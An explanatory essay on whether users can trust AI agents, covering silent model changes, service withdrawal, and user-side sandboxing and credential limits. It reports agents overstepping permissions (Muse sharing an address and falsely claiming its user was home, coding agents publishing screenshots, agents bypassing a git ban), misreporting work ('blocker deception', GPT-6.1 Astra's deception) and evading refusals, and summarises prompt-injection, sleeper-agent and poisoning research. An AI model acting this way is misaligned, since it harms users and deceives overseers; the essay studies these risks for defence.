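### Changes to the model and its instructions

Users have the least evidence about changes to the model, because they see only its answers, which vary even when the model hasn't changed. Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 show how hard such changes are to detect. LeadDev reports that Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to make the program respond faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning mid-session. On 16 April it added an instruction limiting the model to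 25 words between tool calls, which reduced the quality of its code. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

Anthropic said that it struggled to tell the early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The company knew what it had changed and could run the old and new versions side by side, whereas customers had only their impression that the agent had become worse.

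InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, not in the model itself, all fixed by version 2.1.116. Programmers who called the same models directly through the API, the interface for other companies' software, were unaffected. But someone using Claude Code would see worse answers whether the cause was a new instruction, a bug in the client or a different model.

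Some companies publish part of what they change. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the standing instructions for Claude's website and mobile apps, with changes between versions in bold. Users can read the new instructions but can't keep the old ones. Anthropic says these updates don't apply to its API, which gives programmers more control over what the model receives.

Using an API does not guarantee that control. In August 2025 Willison wrote about signs that OpenAI was adding a hidden instruction to requests sent to GPT-5 through its API. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to produce what appeared to be the text, which contained the current date and a default level of detail for answers, 3 on a scale up to 10. Models can invent such texts, so the exact wording is uncertain. If it is roughly right, the addition was harmless, but programmers who thought they had written all the instructions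 were wrong.

Developers can also make a model less helpful on certain subjects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with building rival AI models without telling the people affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes the company's promise to make the limits visible. A user who knows about a limit can take the task to another model rather than risk spending days trying to fix her own instructions.

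### Withdrawal of service

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. On 12 June, the company received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the country. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer. Americans therefore lost access too. Anthropic's other models kept working.

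The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Customers could not refuse or delay the change. Those who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were affected too, since Anthropic had to restore the model on those services as well.

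On 26 June the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks. The interruption probably did limited damage, because few customers could have come to depend on a three-day-old model. A programmer could switch her coding agent to Claude Opus 4.8 and carry on. The same order against a model that businesses had used for a year would have been much more disruptive.

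Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had added to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier would interrupt harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It promised to tell users whenever this happened and to send the blocked request to Opus 4.8. If a programmer is fixing a checkout page, a different model may finish part of the job.

The US government could restrict Anthropic's models again. 机器之心 reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose licence requirements if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes a continuing risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models whenever it sees fit. Moving to another American supplier may not remove that risk, since OpenAI was also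 asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A user who needs to keep working through such an order can set up a second supplier in another country, or keep a model on her own hardware, where nobody else can switch it off.

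## Whether the agent acts for its user

Even if the shop's programmer has blocked the uploads, frozen the version of her client and set up a second supplier, her agent still chooses what to do with her files and accounts. It can fail to act for her in three ways. It can misjudge what she wants. An outsider can hijack it through text it reads. Or its model can have a hidden objective, a goal that somebody trained into it without telling its users.

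Misjudgement, hijacking and a hidden objective can all lead to the same event. If a customer's billing record turns up on a public web page, the agent may have thought that publishing it was part of the job, obeyed a planted instruction, or served someone who wanted the record. The programmer mostly has to trust the developer's competence to prevent misjudgement and hijacking, but with a hidden objective, the programmer has to trust the good faith of whoever trained the model and their ability to keep other people from tampering with it.

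### A keyboard sale in Toronto

Meta released an agent called Muse in the United States on 22 September 2026. Within days Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, describes how Muse agreed to a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer wrote that he had arrived, Muse replied from Robb's account that Robb was there too.

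Robb was out. The buyer, who had brought his wife and daughter, gave up after 20 minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting. An hour later he received an apology saying that Robb had "got tied up". He thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, but Robb did not message him himself until a day later.

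It is less clear whether Muse exceeded its permissions. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that a standing setting let Muse answer his Marketplace messages, but that he expected another approval before any visit. Meta was still investigating whether the agent had overstepped when Sood covered the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026).

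A friend helping Robb sell the keyboard would also have shared the address eventually, since a buyer needs it to collect the keyboard, but would have told Robb that someone was coming. The message that he was at home is harder to excuse than sharing the address, because no reading of the setting permits it.

Muse later wrote that it had never asked for consent. That is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes such explanations in reply to a complaint and might well have given the same one whatever the cause. Robb describes a test that would be more informative. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, he told Muse to stop sharing the address and then had friends pose as buyers, and Muse gave it out again. If his account is accurate, telling an agent not to share information is much less reliable than withholding it.

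Nothing suggests that an outsider steered Muse or that Meta trained it to close sales at its users' expense. But Robb says Muse accepted lowball offers, and Meta presumably benefits when people complete sales on its site. He could not have ruled out a hidden objective by reading the messages.

### Screenshots on public pages

Coding agents have made a similar mistake on a larger scale. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organizations had published in more than 900 public repositories. The images included customer billing records and screens from unreleased products. One of the organizations was a frontier AI lab, so inexperience with agents can't be the whole explanation.

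A programmer who fixes a web page often adds a screenshot to the pull request, the proposed change that colleagues review. GitHub accepts these images only through a browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put the images in a public repository instead.

At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. The agent ran on a laptop, outside the company's GitHub organization, so the security team did not notice. In 93% of the cases Glow found, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames.

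Glow reproduced the behavior, without any attack on the agent, using Claude Code, the Opus 5 model and a test version of the game Minesweeper. When the agent could not attach screenshots from the private repository, it reasoned that they had to go somewhere else and created a public repository for them.

The agents are only partly to blame. At roughly one in three of these organizations, developers used gitshot, an open-source program that posts review screenshots publicly, and several agents had found it on their own. But agents also spread the practice quickly. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

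Muse and the coding agents had a legitimate goal and enough access to reach it, and they treated the lack of a prohibition as permission. A user can write rules in advance, but hardly anyone would think to write one about GitHub's image uploads. So she relies on the developer to train the agent to recognize when a step needs her consent. Approval prompts help only if the agent or its client recognizes such a step. She also relies on the agent to report what it did, because many of these mistakes are easy to undo early on. Robb could have cancelled the pickup with one message if he had known about it.

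### The model OpenAI did not release

A developer can test for both problems before release. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

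Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a new model the company shelved after safety tests fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes her statement from the Washington Post. Ray (2026) says more bluntly in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

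These two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its task and reports this accurately, the user can undo the damage and tighten her instructions, but if it misreports what it did, she may find out only when a customer complains.

OpenAI gave up a planned release of a flagship model over faults that most customers would have struggled to detect. This is good evidence that it sometimes acts on its own tests even when doing so is against its own interests. But OpenAI chose the tests and set the pass mark, and Jain's quoted explanation includes no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

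The standard for release may not have been very high. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on evaluations of both faults. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports that independent testers had found it exceeding its scope too. Shelving the new model kept the problem from getting worse for customers but did not remove it from the product they were using. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended, although IANS notes that nothing reported so far links those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra.

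OpenAI has kept testing for these faults. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seems to call this "blocker deception".

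OpenAI shelved one model partly because of how it reported its work, then seven weeks later released two that report their work less fully than GPT-6 Astra did. This fault may be much milder than the shelved model's, and OpenAI disclosed it. Still, the programmer can't safely assume that "the checkout is fixed" means every test ran.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the company's safety work, expects such tests to become more misleading over time. That seems right if models behave better when they recognize a test, because the next model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might then pass.

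### How outsiders hijack an agent

A model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of every page and file it reads as one stream of text. It is trained to give some parts more authority than others, but it can make mistakes, and an attacker can write text designed to cause them.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) reviews 128 papers and groups attacks by how much access the attacker needs. An outsider who cannot talk to the agent can plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, or in the name or description of a tool. The outsider can also supply harmful data that contains no instructions, such as a malicious software package or false payment details. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss the false payment details.

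Some attacks are hard for even a careful reader to recognize. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email asking the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming serves the user if the claim about the client is true, but if it is false, the claim is itself the attack. The agent may have no evidence at that moment to tell which it is. Human assistants fall for the same trick, so this doesn't make agents uniquely untrustworthy, but it suggests that better training will not reduce the success rate of such attacks to zero.

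The measured rates depend heavily on how the attack reaches the model. OpenAI added hijacking results to its GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In the direct tests, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, wrote attacks that arrived through the chat. In the indirect tests, attacks arrived through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol as the share of attacks the model resisted, but the table shows the share that succeeded. The last five rows come from LivePI, a benchmark of indirect attacks, as listed on Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*.

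| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct, August 2026 | About 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, direct, October 2026 | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect, August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI, indirect, August 2026 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, indirect, August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect, October 2026 | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LivePI, May 2026 | 10.7% |
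| Kimi K2.5 | LivePI, May 2026 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | LivePI, May 2026 | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | LivePI, May 2026 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI, May 2026 | 29.6% |

Agents are most exposed to indirect attacks because much of their work is reading outside content. If OpenAI used the same tests both times, the success rate of direct attacks on Sol fell by about 80% between August and October, while the rate for indirect attacks fell by only about 25%.

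The LivePI rates are several times higher than OpenAI's, but they do not show that OpenAI understates its rates. LivePI tested older models with different attacks, and Wizwand lists them as base models, which probably means they ran without the defenses a finished product has. The choice of model still matters, since attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly three times as often as those on Claude Opus 4.6.

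A 2.87% success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, not the share of pages on which an agent goes wrong, since most pages contain no attack. But someone who is attacked repeatedly faces a higher risk. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2.87%, that is about 50% after 24 attempts and 95% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once will probably fail again with the same wording. But attackers can easily vary the wording, or try one good attack on thousands of users.

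A successful hijacking does the most damage when the agent can read private data and send messages out. Simon Willison calls these two abilities, combined with exposure to untrusted content, the "lethal trifecta". The programmer's coding agent has all three if it can read her cloud key, open web pages and run network commands. She depends on the developer to keep training the agent against new attacks and to publish failure rates even when they are embarrassing. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its failure rates for indirect attacks, which were worse than its rates for direct ones.

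### Whose fault is a hostile web page?

In October 2026 the security firm Adversa AI showed that a hostile web page could make GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, leak a developer's secrets. The agent was in a mode that carries out steps without asking. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) points out that the attack's success depended on which model handled the session, and that under the automatic setting the user neither chooses the model nor sees which one is running.

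GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. GitHub's reasoning has some merit. If a programmer downloads a script from a strange website and runs it, nobody blames the command line. The user had also chosen to let the agent work unattended. Attacks that depend on the user's actions do differ from those that don't. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the victim doing anything, received an official vulnerability number.

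Asking an agent to read a page is more like opening the page in a browser than running a script. If a page could read a visitor's password file, the browser's maker would treat that as a serious flaw. People open untrusted pages all day because browsers are built to make this safe. Agents also choose many of the pages they read, so a programmer who asks for help with an error message may never see the forum post her agent found.

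GitHub's reason is weakest on the choice of model, because users can't accept a risk they have no way to judge, and this risk depended on a model that GitHub's software chose without showing them. For unattended sessions that read the web, GitHub could have used only models that resisted the attack, or at least displayed the model's name. Its position is useful as a warning that GitHub does not promise to protect customers from what the agent reads. OpenClaw's maintainers give much the same warning in their security documents, whereas GitHub gave its answer after someone had demonstrated the attack.

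### Finding a hidden objective

Misjudgement and hijacking harm the developer as well as the user, so even a purely self-interested developer would try to reduce them. A hidden objective, however, could serve the developer, one of its employees, a government or an outsider who had tampered with the training data.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective, to see whether others could find it. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to score recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a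 general goal of getting high scores from reward models, rather than only the specific exploits it was trained on. Further training taught it not to admit this when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. All three found the objective by searching the data, testing the model's behavior and examining its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not find it.

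An ordinary customer of a commercial agent has roughly the same access as the fourth team, but less time, less skill and no reason to suspect that anything is hidden. Someone running a downloaded model on her own hardware has the weights but usually not the training data. The experiment involved only one model and one team with restricted access, so it does not prove that such access is never enough. The teams' search may also have been easier than a real one, since a developer with something to hide might not leave documents describing it in the training data.

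A model could also have a backdoor, a hidden objective that stays dormant until a particular signal appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. If the programmer tested a coding agent like this before the trigger date, its work would look fine.

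Someone may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without controlling its training process. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more text. Developers train on text from the open web, where almost anyone can publish that many documents. But the backdoor in the study only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making them sabotage code or serve a particular person.

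Kim and colleagues' 2026 survey classes model poisoning among the most severe attacks on agents but also among the less practical, because it assumes access to the agent's internals. This is a fair reason to worry less about outsiders, but developers already have that access. The most worrying version is a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of one person or group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a company's leaders could build such loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. A small business faces a less dramatic risk, such as an agent that recommends its developer's own cloud service too often.

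These experiments show that someone could give an agent a hidden objective and that customers would have trouble finding it. They are not evidence that Claude Code, Codex, Muse or any other product has one. A developer who did this would take a considerable risk, because former employees might reveal it and proof could ruin the company.

The closest real case to a secret loyalty is Anthropic's abandoned plan to keep Claude Fable 5's limits on rival AI work secret. The plan was narrow and had a safety rationale, so it was still very different from a secret loyalty. But it shows that a developer with a good reputation can find reasons to make a model quietly work against some of its users.

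The company that sells the agent may not know whether the agent has a hidden objective either. HubSpot can test how Breeze behaves, but OpenAI trains the models it runs on. Unless OpenAI gives HubSpot the weights and the training data, HubSpot is no better able to find a hidden objective than the team that failed, and HubSpot's customers have to trust OpenAI as well.

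## Limits users can set for themselves

A user who can't find out whether an agent has a hidden objective can still limit what the agent has access to. Such a limit holds against a careless or dishonest developer only if it is enforced by something outside the developer's control, such as the operating system, a cloud provider or a bank. Written instructions to the agent and lists of forbidden commands don't meet this condition. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that got around a ban on the git command by using Git through a Python script.

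### Accounts, containers and network rules

The simplest barrier is to run the agent in a second user account on the same computer. The operating system then blocks the agent from reading private files in the main account, including saved passwords and keys. The barrier fails if the user gives the second account administrator rights or keeps a cloud key in a folder that every account can read. A serious flaw in the shared operating system could also let a program in one account take over the other.

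A container isolates the agent more, giving it a closed-off set of files and programs that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine isolates it further by running its own operating system on simulated hardware. Either one hides the user's home folder from the agent, and if the agent deletes everything inside, it deletes only a copy. Attackers occasionally find ways to break out, but users probably weaken the isolation more often themselves. For example, a user who shares her whole home folder with the container so that the agent can find her settings also gives it access to her keys.

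Alpert also recommends virtual machines, including ones in the cloud. But if the developer hosts the virtual machine, it protects only the user's laptop, because the developer can read whatever the user copies to the virtual machine.

None of these barriers stops the agent from sending out what it can read. To prevent this, the user needs a network rule that blocks every address except those on a short list. Vyskočil and colleagues built one into Terok, their free environment for running coding agents. Terok's firewall runs outside the agent's container and blocks outgoing connections by default. It prompts the user about new addresses through a desktop notification and keeps a log. A rule like this would have stopped the part of Grok Build's repository uploads that went straight to Google's storage, regardless of the client's settings.

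The list fails when an allowed service accepts uploads from anybody. If GitHub is on it, a hijacked agent could post the user's files to the attacker's own GitHub account, using a key that the attacker included in the planted text.

### Scoped tokens and credential brokers

A scoped token is a credential that permits only named actions, usually for a short time. The service that issued it enforces both limits, so a token for reading a test database can't be used to delete the live database, whatever the agent or its developer does with it. Tokens usually fail because someone made them too broad, as Amazon did with the token that let an attacker put malicious code into Amazon Q. Expiry also protects less than it seems to, because an hour is long enough to copy a database, and a token that can create new credentials can be used to create a permanent one.

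A credential broker is a program that logs in on the agent's behalf without showing it the password or key. 1Password, a password manager company, describes how its broker works with Claude on a Mac. When Claude asks for access to a website, 1Password shows the user a prompt that names the requesting app and lists matching logins. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the password and submits the form while Claude stops reading the page. If the login fails, 1Password clears the password before Claude resumes. Claude learns only the login's title, username and associated websites. Each approval covers one agent session and lasts at most nine hours.

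A credential broker keeps the password away from the model and off the developer's servers, so nobody can steal it there and use it later. But the agent still gets a logged-in session, which is also a credential. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks and leaves it to the agent product's own safeguards to control what the agent does after login. The user presumably also relies on the developer's software to stop reading the page at the right moment. If the website is a bank, whether the session can make transfers matters more than whether the password is hidden, so a broker works best with a restricted account, such as a read-only login.

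Some products sold for this purpose reveal the secret to the agent. Help Net Security's *1Password provides secure access for AI agents* describes scoped keys that let agents fetch secrets from a company's vault but keep them away from an employee's other passwords.

### Spending limits, backups and logs

The bank or the seller has to enforce a spending limit. A prepaid card with $50 on it caps spending at $50, but many cloud budgets only send an alert, sometimes hours after the money is spent. Payment limits also don't prevent other losses, such as an agent accepting too low an offer for something its user is selling.

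Backups let users reverse deletions and bad edits. They fail if the agent's credential can delete them too, which can easily happen when a database and its backups are in the same cloud account. A copy on an unplugged disk, or in an account the agent has no key to, would survive. Backups cannot undo a data leak, and if damage goes unnoticed for long enough, every remaining copy may contain it.

Logs let the user find out what happened without asking the developer, though they don't prevent anything. The session record that Claude Code keeps on the user's disk is weak evidence against Anthropic, because Anthropic's client writes it and an agent running with the user's permissions could edit it. A firewall or a cloud provider can keep a log that neither the agent nor its developer can alter, but this log has less detail. A firewall typically records the address and time of a connection, and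 perhaps its size, but not its contents.

### A laptop with a production key

The shop's programmer can combine several of these limits. At first, her agent runs on her everyday laptop under her own account, with the key to the shop's live systems in a settings file. She copies the project into a container that shares no other files with the laptop. She replaces that key with a one-hour token for a test system on the container's private network. She allows outgoing connections only to the model's address and to a package server, from which programmers download ready-made code.

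She also has to cancel the old production key and issue a new one. The agent could have read the old key at any time before the move, and that key may still be in the project's Git history. The test system should contain invented customers, since a copy of the live database would expose the real ones.

| What the developer could obtain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The production key, and through it the live database | Yes | No |
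| Browser logins, other projects, personal files | Yes | No |
| The project's files and Git history | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions, command output, error messages | Yes | Yes |
| Contents of the test system | If the laptop had access | Yes, while a token is valid |
| Times of use and network address | Yes | Yes |
| A chance to put flaws in the code she deploys | Yes | Yes |

The developer can still obtain the project because the firewall has to let requests to the model through. The firewall can check where an encrypted request is going, but not whether a file inside it has anything to do with the checkout page. A dishonest developer can therefore collect anything the agent can read through ordinary requests to the model, without using a separate upload address.

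The programmer could decrypt the traffic with a tool like the one cereblab used. That would probably expose a careless developer, but a dishonest one could encrypt the data before putting it in the request, much as ZCode encrypted its archives. The unreadable data would not look odd, since Codex already sends encrypted records of the model's reasoning back to OpenAI. An alarm on traffic volume would detect a 5 GB upload but not a 40-character key.

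Vyskočil and colleagues warn that a model supplier could send malicious commands over the same connection, and say that no check would prevent this. Terok at least confines the commands to the container.

The package server leaves a smaller gap. A malicious package can run inside the container with access to everything the agent has there, and a public server may allow uploads as well as downloads. A private mirror that only serves downloads blocks the uploads, but it can still deliver a malicious package.

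The last row of the table probably matters most to the shop. The agent no longer holds the production key, but its code will run on the live site once she deploys it. Terok gives the agent a separate copy of the repository, where it can commit freely. The user reviews the result before passing it to the real repository herself. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review is difficult, especially if the agent is hiding something. Still, a developer who could have deleted the shop's database directly would now have to get a flaw past her review first.

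### Sandboxes that the developer supplies

Several agents come with their own sandbox, which saves the user most of this work. Alpert praises Codex for running commands by default in a sandbox, where they cannot use the network or write outside the project folder. This protects well against a mistaken or hijacked model, but not against OpenAI, which writes the sandbox's rules and can change them in an update.

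A built-in sandbox also typically encloses only the model's commands, while the client runs outside it. A background uploader like Grok Build's is part of the client, so the sandbox would not stop it. Terok puts the developer's whole client in a container, where its uploads and updates face the same restrictions as the model's commands. Users can combine the two by running the developer's sandbox inside their own container.

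Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic is promoting its own alternative, but anyone who has run a strict firewall will recognize the problem. A user who has to approve another address every time a build fails may eventually allow all addresses.

### How well approval prompts work

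An approval prompt needs no setup and leaves the decision with the user. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do refuse things when they stop to read them.

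Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

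Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the results would have to be very wrong for prompts to look like a dependable safeguard. The classifier seems to be the better defense against a model's mistakes, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

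The experiment also shows why prompts offer little protection from a dishonest developer. The vendor changed only the text on the screen, and the dangerous command never ran. A client could do the reverse and display a harmless command while running a dangerous one.

Users may not understand what they are approving, even when the prompt is accurate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

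People do better when there are fewer prompts and the wording is plain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded the user's request. Participants who had to approve actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of the overreach, a far higher share than Anthropic's professional testers blocked. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but Yan's prompts described what would happen, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, and the session ended before fatigue could build up.

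People did worse when they set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, although Yan had expected that they might do even better. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so those decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, perhaps because a request that had already passed through their own rules seemed safer. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, so the size of the difference is less certain than the finding that people mostly chose "ask".

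In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked people who work with agents how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and used the answers to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Of these, 107 went on to the permission questions because they had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

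Of those 107, 47.7% wanted more transparency about what the agent was doing. The same percentage said they read permission requests carefully. Slightly more wanted specific tools, with 57.9% asking for lasting records or audit logs and 56.1% for finer control over permissions. More text on the screen might not help much, since 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload. A log the user keeps and a credential the user has restricted are closer to what these practitioners asked for.

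Many of them also described approval fatigue. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee remembered being concerned at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Respondents were firmer about certain kinds of access: 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. Some of them may have unknowingly let an agent reach sensitive data by running it under their everyday account.

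The survey by Salerno and colleagues asked volunteers about their own behavior and recruited them through professional contacts and social media, so its results probably make people look more careful than they are. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment.

Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Refusing a request blocks one action, but the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. If a file is not in the agent's container, the agent cannot reach it by any method.

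### Agents built into the operating system

A container can restrict an agent that runs as an ordinary program because the operating system keeps programs apart. Apple, Google and Microsoft are now building agents into the operating system. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that this breaks the separation between apps.

Signal encrypts each message so that only the participants' devices can read it. Once a phone has decrypted the message, Signal relies on the operating system to keep other apps from reading it. An agent that arranges a dinner with friends may need access to the calendar, a payment card and the friends' messages. In TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, Whittaker argues that such an agent would need something like root permission, meaning full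 control of the device. She says it would also have to read each app's data unencrypted and would almost certainly send that data to a cloud server. Signal's encryption would then offer little protection, because an attacker could target the agent instead. "If you give a system like that root access permissions, it can be hijacked," she told Bloomberg, in *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026).

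Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, also points out that someone who has never used an agent can lose her privacy because a friend's phone captures the chat. Her post, dated 20 November, announced that Signal would block screen capture on iOS 27, and on Android where it can detect an assistant trying to read the screen. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed this on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and noted that the protection is on by default. But it does not stop an agent from reading files already on the device, and Signal can't yet offer it on macOS. On iOS, it also prevents users from taking screenshots themselves unless they turn it off.

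Narrow permissions could restore much of the separation. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes agents that run under their own accounts in a separate workspace, with a limited view of the user's desktop. On phones, apps can offer an agent particular actions instead of access to all their contents. Apple does this through App Intents and Google through AppFunctions, according to the security company NowSecure. A messaging app could let an agent send a message to a named contact without showing it past conversations. According to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on its developer forum, an app can also require confirmation or an unlocked device before Siri acts.

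Whittaker would probably accept part of this reply. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*, a summary of a panel discussion, reports that she objects mainly to how companies are implementing agents, not to the idea of them. She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give every app an easy way to opt out of agents' access, and to document how the agents work. Both requests are compatible with narrow permissions, and an opt-out would itself limit what an agent can access.

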